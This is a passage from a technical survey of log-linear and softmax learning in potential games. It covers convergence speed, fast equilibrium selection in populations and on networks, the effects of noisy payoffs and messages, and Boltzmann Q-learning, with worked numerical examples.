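A computer can simulate a round of log-linear learning quickly. If play always came close to the highest potential within a number of rounds polynomial in N, the simulation would be a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, the argument rules out only polynomial growth in the number of rounds. The number could still grow faster than any polynomial but slower than exponentially.

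The combination lock gives a stronger result and needs no unproven assumption. A revising player sees the payoffs of A joint actions, one for each position of the dial. Until one of these is the right combination, the players learn only that the combinations they have seen are wrong. After t rounds they have seen at most tA of the A^N combinations. If the right one was chosen at random, the probability that they have found it is at most

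tA/A^N = t/A^(N−1).

The players therefore need at least A^(N−1)/2 rounds for an even chance of finding it. With four positions per dial, that is about 131,000 rounds for 10 players and 137 billion for 20. This limit holds for every learning rule and every β, even if the players remember everything they have seen and coordinate their search perfectly.

The lock is hard only for players who have to discover the payoffs by playing, since anyone who knew the payoffs would know the combination. But the network game is hard even for players who know all the payoffs in advance.

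Both arguments concern the hardest games. Games with interchangeable players avoid the exponential growth because there are few sets of counts to search. Games in which every wrong action lowers the payoff also avoid it, because each player can tell from the payoffs which way to move.

Exponential lower bounds also exist for other learning rules. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) studies players who respond to the total payoff each action would have earned over all past rounds, with an added term that favours mixing between actions. It finds that this rule can be exponentially slower than mirror descent, a related method. These lower bounds do not carry over to log-linear learning, because its players respond only to the others' current actions and keep no such totals.

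## Can moderate randomness reach the better outcome quickly in a large population?

Proofs that log-linear learning selects the potential maximiser usually let β go to infinity, but in a large population the wait to reach the maximiser is also longest when β is large. When everyone interacts with everyone else, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players, so the wait grows exponentially with that number. With 100 players in the two-by-two game, payoffs averaged over all the other players and β = 20, the expected wait for A to take over from B is more than 10^100 rounds.

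Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, ask whether β has to be so large. They measure time in revisions per player, so N rounds make one unit. They call selection fast if, when everyone starts at B, the expected time until half the population plays A stays below a fixed limit however large N is. The limit can be high, so "fast" selection can still take a very long time.

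### Small neighbourhoods

The earliest result of this kind, in Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), is for players on a ring. When players meet only a few neighbours, the risk-dominant action can take over within a reasonable time, whereas when anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines which action a large group plays.

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, outline the proof for a ring where each player has two neighbours. They consider a small block of adjacent players and assume the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever plays A. A few mistakes inside the block are still enough to establish A there, and after some number of periods T the whole block very probably plays it. T depends on the block and the error rate, but not on N. This process runs in every block at the same time, and outsiders who do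 switch to A only help.

Ellison's players make mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of how much payoff they lose. Young (2016), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, proves a similar result for softmax players on a much wider class of networks, those in which everyone belongs to a small "close-knit" group. A group is r-close-knit if, for every subset of its members, the links from the subset into the group number at least r times the sum of the members' link counts. The condition must hold for every subset because a group can begin to abandon the better action through its most weakly connected members.

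In the two-by-two game, a group's r must exceed 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Its potential is then highest when all its members play A, even if everyone outside plays B. Ten adjacent players on a ring are enough, as is a ten-by-ten block on a square grid where each player has four neighbours. A two-by-two block has r = 1/4 and tends to revert to B.

Young's theorem holds for every β above some threshold, and its limit on the wait depends on β but not on N. In a rough calculation for a long ring, with payoffs averaged over the two neighbours and β = 20, a player surrounded by B switches to A about once in nine million revisions, and about six in ten of these switches grow into a block of A. Each end of the block then advances by about 0.76 players per unit of time. Half of the ring plays A after roughly 3,700 revisions per player, compared with more than 10^100 rounds for 100 fully mixed players.

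### Fully mixed populations

Kreindler and Young show that selection can be fast without any neighbourhoods. In their model, a revising player knows the share x of the population that plays A. Two players who both choose B receive 1 each, two who both choose A receive 1 + γ, and a mismatch pays 0. The payoff gain γ measures how much better A is. The probability that the reviser chooses A is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − (2 + γ)x))).

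In a large population, random variation averages out, and x changes at the rate f(x) − x per revision per player. Adoption stops rising at the first point where f(x) = x. If that point is below one half, the population stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N. If the only such point is above one half, a majority adopts A in a limited time. The last step of the proof uses a known approximation theorem, which shows that the chance of a finite population straying far from this average path shrinks exponentially with N.

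The curve f is S-shaped. At a high β it starts near zero, because almost nobody switches when nobody else has, and it crosses the diagonal three times. Lowering β raises the left end of the curve, since more players try A by mistake, and flattens the steep middle. At some β the two lower crossings merge and vanish. With no payoff gain (γ = 0), the steepest slope of f is β/2, so when β is 2 or less the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at one half. Any positive γ moves that crossing above one half.

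Selection is therefore fast for every γ > 0 if β ≤ 2. At β = 2, a player facing a population that all plays B picks A about 12% of the time. For larger β, Kreindler and Young prove that selection is fast if

γ > (exp(β − 1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

At β = 2.94, where the initial error rate is 5%, A must be at least 81% better than B by this formula, though the exact requirement is about 74%. Once A meets the requirement, the wait is short. Kreindler and Young put it at 20 to 50 revisions per player for an error rate of about 5%. If A is twice as good as B, the average path reaches 99% adoption after about 17 revisions per player.

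In the two-by-two game, γ is 0.25. Two B players receive 0.8 instead of 1, so Kreindler and Young's β equals 0.8 times the β used here. Their condition therefore requires β below 3.04, close to the exact threshold of 3.13. The table shows the average path starting from B.

| β | Share on A where adoption can settle | Revisions per player to reach half | Average payoff after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
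| 2 | 75% | 6 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 87% | 9 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 93% | 23 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 6% or 98% | grows exponentially with N | about 0.7 or 0.96 |

At β = 4, adoption gets stuck at 6%, and each additional 100 players multiplies the wait by about 3,000.

### The price of a moderate β

A fixed share of the players keeps choosing the worse action, and a larger population does not reduce it. At β = 3, this share is 6.7%. Reducing it below about 5.7% in this game requires raising β above 3.13, where selection is no longer fast.

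The payoff loss is about twice the share of mistakes, because a player who mistakenly chooses B also lowers the payoff of everyone they meet. At β = 3 the population averages 0.87 instead of 1. At β = 2.5 it averages 0.78, less than the 0.8 it would get if everyone always played B. Fast selection therefore gives a higher average payoff than an error-free B population only if β is between about 2.6 and 3.1. That is a narrow range for anyone who has to set β without knowing the payoffs exactly.

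Kreindler and Young point out that a large population behaves the same way if the players make no mistakes but have different fixed tastes, drawn from an extreme-value distribution. The loss is smaller under this reading, because some of the 6.7% prefer B.

### When β goes to infinity first

Montanari and Saberi's analysis seems to contradict these results, because in it well-connected networks are slow to adopt A. They fix a network and let β go to infinity. The time until everyone plays A then grows like exp(2βΓ), where Γ plays the same role as the barrier D. They calculate Γ as the cutwidth of the slowest part of the network, but subtract a term for A's payoff advantage from each count of links.

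Γ stays bounded as the network grows if players link only to others nearby on a line, a grid or another low-dimensional layout. On a random network where every player has the same number of links, Γ grows in proportion to N if A's advantage is small enough. In the two-by-two game, three links per player are enough for this growth.

Both sets of results are correct, because they take the limits in different orders. Kreindler and Young hold β fixed while N grows. If β goes to infinity in their model, the lower crossings reappear and the fully mixed population becomes slow too. Kreindler and Young also object that Montanari and Saberi's method works only where the wait is very long on every network, since even one player's first switch takes extremely long as the error rate goes to zero.

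The target differs as well. Montanari and Saberi wait for everyone to play A, while fast selection requires only a majority.

In an example by Ellison and colleagues, players on a circle respond to their two neighbours and two random members of the population. At a very low error rate, small clusters of A shrink from the edges and disappear. At a fixed error rate above 6.5%, most of the population adopts A in a bounded time and keeps playing it. Learning is slow as β goes to infinity on Montanari and Saberi's small-world networks, which also mix local and distant links. The comparison is imperfect because their distant links are permanent and their players make mistakes less often when the mistakes lose more payoff.

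### Results for any network

When a designer does not know the network, a result from Kreindler and Young's *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2014) still applies. On any network, softmax players widely adopt the better action in under 80 revisions each if the error rate is at least 5% and the payoff gain is at least 150%. The result weights each player by their number of links, so "widely" is a weaker claim on networks where some players have more links than others. On a star-shaped network, the central player has half the total weight.

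Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, remove this weakness. Their bound counts players equally. It also covers one-way influence and networks that change during play. Let r(x) be the probability of choosing A when a share x of a player's neighbours plays A. Draw a straight line that meets r at x = 1 and never rises above it, with its left end as high as possible. Write L(0) for the height of that left end and p for the point where the line crosses the diagonal. If L(0) is positive, the expected number of revisions per player until a share q < p plays A is at most

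(7.2/L(0)) × (1 + log(p/(p − q))).

The proof replaces r with the line, which can only slow adoption. A player who follows the line acts as if they occasionally toss a coin that lands on A with probability p, and otherwise copy a random neighbour. After enough revisions, most players' actions trace back to some coin toss, whatever the network. The rest of the proof bounds the chance that these tosses produce too few A's.

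In the two-by-two game at β = 2.5, p is 0.52 and the bound for reaching half the population is about 390 revisions per player, while the fully mixed population needs nine. At β = 3, p is only 0.35, so the theorem no longer guarantees majority adoption, although the fully mixed population still reaches it. If L(0) is negative, adoption can stay low on some networks for a time that grows without limit as players are added.

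These results all concern coordination games with a clear better action. Moderate randomness is not enough in every game. *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) gives a counterexample with three players and eight strategies in total, where a separate population fills each player's role. Players compare their payoff with that of a random alternative and are more likely to switch if the gain is larger. When random shocks hit each player independently, the time to get near an equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size. Shocks that hit many players at once, such as a cost that temporarily keeps all users of one action from leaving it, keep this time bounded as the population grows.

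### Players who observe only a few others

The players in Kreindler and Young's main model know exactly how rare A is, and this knowledge is what keeps them at B when β is high. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies players who look at k random members of the population and apply the softmax to the payoffs that this sample implies. Suppose matching on A pays s and matching on B pays t, with s > t. The average dynamics then have a single resting point at every β, and reach it from any start, exactly when

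k ≤ 1 + s/t.

As β goes to infinity, that point moves toward the state where everyone plays A. If k is larger, there are three resting points once β is high enough, and a population that starts at B can get stuck again.

The condition means that one A in the sample is enough to make A at least as attractive as B. In the two-by-two game the limit on sample size is 2.25, so the condition holds for samples of one or two. A player who sees one A and one B expects 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B. When A is rare, the chance of seeing at least one A in a sample of two is almost twice A's share of the population, so A spreads. In a sample of three, a player needs to see two A's, which rarely happens at the start. The table gives the values for β = 5, again for a large population that starts at B.

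| Others observed | Long-run share on A | Revisions per player to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 47 |
| 2 | 97% | 11 |
| Everyone | 99% | grows exponentially with N |

With samples of two, β can therefore rise well above 3.13, and the share of players on the worse action falls from 6.7% at β = 3 to 2.7% at β = 5.

The wait can be long even with a single resting point. With samples of one, players mostly copy whatever they see, so A has almost no tendency to spread. At β = 20, it takes about six million revisions per player for half the population to play A, compared with about 21 with samples of two. The figure of 21 assumes many millions of players, so that some try A almost immediately. With 1,000 players and samples of two, it takes about 20,000 revisions per player before someone tries A and others follow.

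Osawa's result describes the average path of a very large population. For finite populations, Kreindler and Young had already proved that selection is fast at every fixed β when k is at least 3 and the payoff gain γ exceeds k − 2. Osawa adds the case where γ equals k − 2, and shows that when γ is below k − 2, the problem of several resting points always recurs at a high enough β.

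## What changes when payoffs are noisy or only partly observed?

So far, we have assumed that a revising player knows the exact payoff of every available action. Real players often have to measure these payoffs, so "sample complexity" can mean either the number of rounds or the number of payoff observations. Theorem 3 of Maddux and colleagues and the other bounds on learning time are for the number of rounds. If a revising player has A actions and measures each payoff n times, T rounds require T × A × n observations. A larger β increases both the number of rounds and the n that a player needs.

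### Why the number of measurements grows like β²

Under the softmax, the log-odds of action x over action y are β times the difference between their payoffs. If each payoff estimate can be wrong by up to e, the difference can be wrong by up to 2e and the log-odds by up to 2βe. The odds can therefore be off by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, when e = 1/β, but by a factor of only about 1.2 when e = 1/(10β). Errors must stay below about 1/β for the players to choose actions with roughly the intended probabilities.

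Averaging n independent measurements with standard deviation σ leaves a typical error of σ/√n. Bringing this down to 1/β takes

n = (βσ)²

measurements of each payoff. The gap bound sets β at log(M/δ)/Δ, so n is about (σ log(M/δ)/Δ)². Halving the gap quadruples the number of measurements per payoff.

In the two-by-two game at β = 20, if every measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives 100 measurements per payoff. The table shows the results with fewer.

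| Measurements per payoff | Long-run probability of (A,A) | Expected rounds from (B,B) to (A,A) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs | 0.98 | 18 million |
| 100 | 0.98 | 6.5 million |
| 10 | 0.96 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 17 |

With 100 measurements, noise makes every mistake that lowers a player's payoff about 2.7 times as likely, however large the loss. The odds of (A,A) over (B,B) therefore do not change, and learning takes less time. With a single measurement, noise causes most mistakes, and raising β does not help. Even at infinite β, the players would be at (A,A) in only 57% of rounds.

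The row for ten measurements shows that (βσ)² is a cautious choice. Fresh noise adds exploration, and here it works better than the exploration the softmax provides. With exact payoffs, a β of 15.5 gives the same long-run probability of 0.96, but the wait is about 490,000 rounds. The difference arises because, under normally distributed noise, the probability of a mistake falls with the square of the payoff lost, so players abandon (A,A) much more rarely than (B,B). In other games, the same noise could favour a joint action that does not maximise the potential, because play no longer follows the Gibbs distribution.

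Averaging does not remove an error that is the same every time, such as one from a miscalibrated sensor. If the players' measurements of the payoff of (B,B) are 0.3 too high, they will settle on (B,B), and a larger β will make them leave it less often. When all players share the same payoff and the same errors, the best joint action still looks best as long as every error is smaller than Δ/2 in size.

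### Comparing two actions at a time

Binary log-linear learning reduces the number of payoffs that a player needs in each round. The revising player draws one trial action uniformly at random and compares it with the current action. The player then switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β × (current payoff − trial payoff))).

The long-run distribution is the same as before. For two joint actions a and b that differ in one player's action, the probability of moving from a to b is

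(1/N) × (1/A) × exp(βUᵢ(b)) / (exp(βUᵢ(a)) + exp(βUᵢ(b))).

The probability of moving from b to a has the same denominator as the probability of moving from a to b, so the ratio of the second to the first is again exp(β[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]), and the Gibbs distribution satisfies detailed balance. All the earlier results about how large β must be in the long run therefore still apply.

The binary rule also works when players cannot reach every action in one step. In the earlier example, Column gives up 9 by moving from Up–Right to Middle. Under the binary rule, Column then compares only Middle with Left, which both pay 0. The total sacrifice falls from 18 to 9, below the 10 required to return, so the best joint action prevails at large β. Shamma notes that the usual formula for the long-run distribution no longer applies under such restrictions. If players can reverse every allowed move, however,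 the formula only needs each Gibbs weight multiplied by the number of actions each player can choose from at that joint action.

The standard rule uses A payoffs per round and the binary rule uses two. Theorem 7 of Maddux and colleagues gives the binary rule a learning-time bound eight times larger, because the smallest probability of picking a given action is half as large in their analysis and the bound depends on the inverse cube of that probability. Counted in observed payoffs rather than rounds, the binary rule therefore has the smaller bound only if A is above 16.

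Maddux and colleagues ask whether two payoffs per round are sufficient or whether their bounds are loose. A direct comparison suggests that the bounds are loose. When a player's current action is much better than all the others, as in a trap, the standard rule picks a particular alternative whose payoff is lower by c with probability of about exp(−βc). The binary rule must first draw that alternative as the trial, which has probability 1/A, so the escape takes A times as many rounds. Because the binary rule observes two payoffs per round instead of A, it uses about twice as many observations in total.

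This is also roughly the worst case. The binary rule makes each possible move with at least 1/A of the standard rule's probability, and the two rules have the same long-run distribution, so the slowest effects of the starting point fade at least 1/A times as fast as under the standard rule. The binary rule's main advantage is that no player has to evaluate a long list of actions in a single round.

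### Learning only from the payoff received

Even the binary rule assumes that a player can find out what an untried action would have paid. Marden and Shamma designed a version for players who see only the payoff of the action they actually took. Each player remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff, and a round has two steps:

1. With a small probability w, the player experiments with a random action. Otherwise the player repeats the baseline action.
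2. The player compares the payoff just received with the baseline payoff using the softmax. Either the new action and payoff become the baseline, or the old baseline stays.

All the players follow these steps at once, so nobody needs to select one player per round. As β goes to infinity, only potential maximisers remain stochastically stable.

The experimentation probability w must shrink as β grows. In the stag hunt with θ = 0.6, the potential is higher when both players stay out. In each round, there is a probability of (w/2)² that both experiment with the joint task. Each then receives 0.4 instead of 0 and will almost certainly adopt it. Abandoning the joint task always requires someone to accept a loss, which becomes rarer as β rises. If w stays fixed, the players therefore end up doing the joint task, which gives them higher payoffs but does not maximise the potential. Smaller values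 of w prevent this but slow learning, because a player learns about other actions only by experimenting.

The same difficulty arises with full information when groups of players revise at once. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the stochastically stable joint actions may then fail to maximise the potential.

In the payoff-based rule, one unusually lucky measurement could also become the baseline. Leslie and Marden (2011) proved in *Equilibrium selection in potential games with noisy rewards* that a version of this rule still makes only potential maximisers stochastically stable when rewards are noisy. They wrote that no earlier algorithm had this guarantee. Like other results on stochastic stability, their result describes the limit as randomness vanishes and does not give a β for a limited number of observations.

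### How small the noise must be for the guarantees

Maddux and colleagues do give finite-time guarantees with noise. Their Theorem 9 covers any learning rule whose transition probabilities are close to those of log-linear learning. The expected shortfall is then at most ε plus a penalty proportional to the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Corollary 10 applies this to payoffs with an error of at most ξ, where ξ is no larger than 1/(2β). The penalty is

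(7/(2N)) × L × A^(3N/2) × βξ.

The difficulty is that the constant L contains the factor exp(4β) from Theorem 3. For two players with ten actions each, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the prescribed β is about 90 and L is about 10^164. To keep the penalty below 0.05, ξ must be below about 10^−170. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are around 10^−16, so the corollary gives no practical guarantee at this β. The time bound is also worse than in Theorem 3, with an exponent of at least β(N + 3) instead of 4β.

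A different argument tolerates far more noise. The Markov chain tree theorem expresses each long-run probability as a ratio of sums, in which every term is a product of M − 1 transition probabilities. An error of up to ξ in the payoffs changes each transition probability by a factor of at most exp(2βξ), so it changes each long-run probability by a factor of at most

exp(4βξ(M − 1)).

In the ten-by-ten game, an error of 0.00002 can therefore at most double the long-run shortfall.

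The same reasoning leads to a condition that Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux, in *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*, derive by another route. They study phones that communicate directly with each other and reuse the channels of ordinary calls. Each device chooses a channel and a transmission power, and its payoff depends on noisy estimates of data rates. The devices follow the binary rule, with a base station selecting who revises. If the noise lies in an interval of length ℓ and each payoff is measured once, the potential maximisers remain the only stochastically stable joint actions provided that

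ℓ < Δ / (2(M − 1)).

This limit is tiny in large games. With a gap of 0.1, it is 0.0005 for 100 joint actions and 0.00000005 for a million. It is also conservative. In the two-by-two game it is 0.033, but the worst persistent errors reverse the preference for (A,A) only when ℓ exceeds 0.1. If the noise is redrawn every round, (A,A) stays the only stable joint action for any ℓ below 1.

Ali and colleagues relax the limit by averaging repeated measurements of each payoff. For normally distributed noise and large β, about 8σ²β³ measurements per payoff are enough to meet their condition. The power of β is three instead of two because the condition requires the probability that an averaged comparison is off by more than about 1/β to be below exp(−2β).

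For this kind of noise, a number of measurements proportional to β² is enough. The probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by c is at least its noise-free value and at most exp(−βc + β²σ²/n), where n is the number of measurements per payoff. With n = (βσ)², the noise raises this upper bound by a factor of about 2.7, and a constant factor does not affect which joint actions are stable as β grows. At β = 100 and σ = 0.05, this formula gives 25 measurements per payoff, while the condition of Ali and colleagues gives about 21,000.

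In the simulations, with 20 users and five channels, a single measurement per payoff caused large swings in the total data rate when the noise range was 5% or 10% of the highest potential. With enough measurements, the algorithm settled near the maximum and beat a simple heuristic that had exact information about every channel. The comparison counts iterations, each of which includes all the measurements for that step, so a real network would need much longer than the plots suggest.

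### Exploration that ignores payoffs

Players may also sometimes act at random, whatever the payoffs. Maddux and colleagues model this with a rule under which the revising player picks uniformly at random with probability r and otherwise follows the softmax. Corollary 11 again guarantees a small shortfall if r is small enough, which for the ten-by-ten game means about 10^−167. The tree argument allows a larger r, about 10^−41, but this is still extremely small.

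Much of the severity here is real. At β = 20 in the two-by-two game, (A,A) prevails only because a revising player abandons it about 2 times per billion turns, compared with about 110 times per billion for (B,B). Uniform exploration adds the same amount to both rates, and the table shows how quickly this erases the preference for (A,A).

| Probability of a uniformly random choice | Odds of (A,A) over (B,B) at β = 20 |
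|---|---|
| 0 | 55 to 1 |
| 10^−9 | 44 to 1 |
| 10^−8 | 17 to 1 |
| 10^−6 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 1 |

A designer who wants the potential maximiser should therefore not add a fixed 1% of random play to avoid getting stuck. Lowering β also speeds up learning, and it keeps mistakes that lose more payoff rarer than those that lose less. Uniform exploration does less damage when β is small. At β = 5, adding 1% lowers the odds from 2.7 to 2.0.

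### Unreliable messages between neighbours

Players who know the payoffs may still be unsure what the others are doing. Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks*, study agents on a network who earn a payoff for each neighbour they match. Before revising, an agent receives a message from each neighbour about that neighbour's action. Each message has a probability p of arriving reversed on one type of link, and the same probability of getting lost on another.

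If the agent averages many messages from each neighbour before applying the softmax, play follows the Gibbs distribution exactly, but with β replaced by κβ. When a fraction p of messages is reversed, κ is 1 − 2p, and when a fraction p is lost, κ is 1 − p. For example, if 20% of messages arrive reversed, κ is 0.6, and dividing the intended β by 0.6 restores the noise-free behaviour. If links differ in reliability, each link's weight in the potential is multiplied by its own κ.

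This rescaling works only if both actions are equally good. In the two-by-two game, reversed messages shrink the apparent difference between the two actions by the same amount at (A,A) and at (B,B). If 10% of messages arrive reversed, the apparent payoff loss from abandoning (A,A) falls from 1 to 0.82, and the loss from abandoning (B,B) falls from 0.8 to 0.62. The gap between these losses is still 0.2, so players at β = 20 still spend 98% of rounds at (A,A), while the expected wait falls from 18 million rounds to about 490,000.

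Akyol and Vasconcelos show that when agents act on only one message from each neighbour, play generally has no Gibbs distribution, although for small β it behaves to first order as if β were κβ. Raising β cannot compensate for the noise. Suppose an agent on a ring has two neighbours who both play A, and 10% of messages are reversed. Both messages are wrong 1% of the time, and exactly one is wrong 18% of the time, in which case the agent chooses at random. The agent therefore picks the wrong action in 10% of its turns, even at infinite β. With five messages per neighbour, this falls to 0.09%.

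The paper's simulations show the same pattern on networks of 100 agents, including rings, grids, random networks and stars. At β = 0.5, single messages did about as well as averaged ones. At β = 2, averaging clearly improved coordination, and five to ten messages per neighbour gave most of the improvement. An agent can also decide what each neighbour is doing by taking a majority vote over that neighbour's messages. If each message has a 20% chance of being reversed, a vote over five messages is wrong 5.8% of the time, which raises κ from 0.6 to 0.88.

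### When agents lose sight of each other

Sometimes no messages arrive at all. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, consider agents that each choose one resource to cover. The system's value is the total value of the covered resources, and an agent's payoff is the value its choice adds, so the total value is the game's potential function. An agent that has lost communication calculates its payoffs as if nobody else were present. An operator may have to set the temperature, 1/β, without knowing whether communication will hold.

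In the main example, one of 100 agents always covers a central resource worth 1. Each of the other 99 can cover it too, or choose one of its own resources, which are one worth 0.75, one worth 0.25 and 25 worth 0.01 each. The best arrangement has each of the 99 on its own 0.75 resource, for a total of 75.25. With communication, the agents can see that the central resource is already covered, so joining it adds nothing. Without communication, agents with a high β all choose the central resource, and the total falls to about 1.

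At a temperature of 0.107 (β of about 9.3), performance with communication is 3% below the optimum. Hill and colleagues report a gain of 10% when communication fails. In this game, that is a rise from 1.3% of the optimum to about 10%, because each agent without communication picks its 0.75 resource in only 9% of its turns.

More randomness helps only a little. Agents without communication do best at a temperature of around 0.23, where they reach about 22% of the optimum, but agents with communication reach only half of the optimum at that temperature. Hill and colleagues note that other randomised algorithms guarantee about 63% of the optimum without communication, although this guarantee does not improve when agents can communicate.

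Their first theorem states that every game has a temperature at which performance with communication is as close to the optimum as desired and performance without it is above zero. The guarantee for performance without communication is weak, because at any positive temperature the agents sometimes find a good arrangement by chance.

Their second theorem rules out a stronger guarantee. For any rule an operator uses to set the temperature from the description of the game, there are games in which performance without communication is arbitrarily poor. The proof adds a growing number of nearly worthless resources to the example above. If the temperature stays above some fixed level, agents without communication eventually spend almost all their time on these resources. If it falls towards zero, they crowd into the centre instead.

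Hill and colleagues tested two temperature rules on games with 100 agents and up to 100 nearly worthless resources per agent. The first sets the temperature to the value of each agent's best private resource, and the second divides that value by the logarithm of the number of available resources. With 100 nearly worthless resources per agent, the first rule gave about 6% of the optimum when the best private resource was worth 0.7, and the second gave about 4% when it was worth 0.5.

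With m nearly worthless resources, an agent without communication picks its 0.75 resource with a probability of about exp(0.75β)/(exp(β) + m). With the best β for each m, this probability falls only in proportion to m^(−1/4), so it takes 16 times as many worthless resources to halve it. Removing poor resources from the agents' lists before play begins therefore helps in this game, and it also allows a smaller β when communication works.

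## Does the same trade-off hold for learners that estimate action values?

Log-linear learners know what each of their actions would pay against the others' current actions, and the others hold still while one player revises. Many learning programs have neither advantage. In Boltzmann Q-learning, a standard method from reinforcement learning, each player keeps an estimate Q(x) of the payoff of each of its own actions. All players act at once in every round. Each draws an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(x)), receives a payoff r, and updates the estimate for the action it played:

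Q(x) ← (1 − α)Q(x) + αr.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new payoff moves the estimate. If α is small, Q(x) is close to the average payoff from the last 1/α or so times the player chose x. The player does not see the others' actions and need not know that other players exist. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) calls such players independent learners.

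Some papers, including *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues), leave out the α in front of the payoff. The estimates then settle at 1/α times the average payoffs, so the players behave as if their rationality parameter were β/α.

### Logit equilibria

Suppose that, in the two-by-two game, a player's partner chooses A in 60% of rounds. The player's estimates settle near 0.6 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for B. With a small α, the partner's action in any one round barely changes these estimates, so Q-learners randomise almost independently of each other. Log-linear learners react to the partner's latest action, so their actions become correlated and long-run play follows the Gibbs distribution.

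Play can rest only where every player's probabilities are the softmax response to the other players' probabilities. Such a point is a logit equilibrium, which many authors call a quantal response equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that a continuous-time version of Q-learning always converges to logit equilibria in potential games, even if the players have different values of β. Their proof uses the sum

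average potential + (1/β) × (the players' entropies, added up),

which rises along every path until play reaches an equilibrium.

This sum, average potential plus 1/β times the entropy, also explains the difference from log-linear learning. Over all distributions of the joint action, it has a single peak, at the Gibbs distribution. Independent players can reach only the distributions in which their actions are uncorrelated. On this smaller set the sum can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one learning reaches.

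The value of the highest peak is at least the highest potential Φ*, because always playing the maximiser gives exactly Φ*. The average potential at that peak therefore falls short of Φ* by at most (N log A)/β, as in the entropy bound for log-linear learning. At a lower peak, the shortfall can remain large at any β.

### Two players who estimate payoffs

In the two-by-two game, both players choose A with the same probability x at every logit equilibrium, and

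x = 1 / (1 + exp(β(0.8 − 1.8x))).

This is the equation for Kreindler and Young's fully mixed population, because a player who faces a partner's average behaviour is in the same position as one who faces a large population. The threshold is therefore again about 3.13, with one solution below it and three above.

The table compares these equilibria with the long-run play of log-linear learners. The last column gives the number of rounds, at α = 0.01, until two players choose A half of the time, starting from estimates of 0 for A and 0.8 for B, which they would have after a long spell at (B,B). The calculation replaces each payoff with its average and updates both estimates in every round. Players who update only the estimate for the action they chose take longer, because they rarely choose A at first.

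| β | Probability of A at equilibrium | Both choose A | Both choose A under log-linear learning | Rounds to leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.02 or 0.99 | below 0.001 or 0.99 | 0.72 | never |

As with log-linear learners, a larger β means better play but a longer wait. The wait grows steadily with β for log-linear learners, but for learners that estimate action values it becomes infinite at β = 3.13. Above that value, there is a second stable equilibrium in which the players mostly choose B. They choose A 23% of the time when this equilibrium first appears and 2% of the time at β = 5. Chance runs of payoffs can still push real learners out of it, but rarely if α is small.

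Just below the threshold, the Q-learners do better than the log-linear learners. At β = 3, both Q-learners play A in 87% of rounds, compared with 61% for the log-linear learners. This is because a Q-learner whose partner usually plays A expects only about 0.05 from B, while a log-linear learner expects 0.8 from B whenever its partner is playing B.

When β is above the threshold, the players' starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. At β = 5, two players who begin with the same probability of choosing A move to the better equilibrium if that probability is above 0.40, and to the worse one if it is below. The first round can also determine the outcome when each player's estimates start at zero and the first payoff from an action becomes the estimate for that action. If both players choose B first, each then chooses A with a probability of only 0.018, and they stay near (B,B).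 At β = 3, players who begin this way eventually leave (B,B).

### Raising the parameter slowly

One way to avoid the trap is to start with a small β and then increase it. At β = 0 both players choose at random, so A yields 0.5 on average and B yields 0.4. A slight increase in β makes both players choose A more often, which makes A more attractive still. By the time the trap appears, at β = 3.13, the players choose A 94% of the time and are far from it. They stay near (A,A) as β rises further.

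Lowering β can also free players who are already stuck near (B,B). As β falls slowly from 5, their probability of choosing A rises from 2% to 23%. When β passes 3.13, the equilibrium they were following disappears and they move to one where they choose A with probability 94%. Raising β again does not bring them back to (B,B). Leonardos and Piliouras describe these jumps with catastrophe theory, which studies how a gradual change in a parameter can cause an abrupt change in a system's behaviour.

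They find that in coordination games where the players' interests agree, enough exploration by even one player has this effect. In the two-by-two game, if one player chooses at random, a partner with β = 5 picks A 62% of the time. So when the first player's β rises again, A is the better choice for both.

This procedure selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a stag hunt can be worse for everybody. In the version Leonardos and Piliouras use, both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 1.5 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating yields 1.5 on average and not cooperating yields 1.75. Players who start out cooperating, explore widely and then stop exploring therefore end up with 1.5 each instead of 3. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number M there are potential games in which a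 period of exploration multiplies the players' payoffs by at least M, and others in which it divides them by at least M.

If the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, the result depends on how much each player explores and when. An example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which the two players get 1.5 and 1 at one equilibrium, and 1 and 2 at the other.

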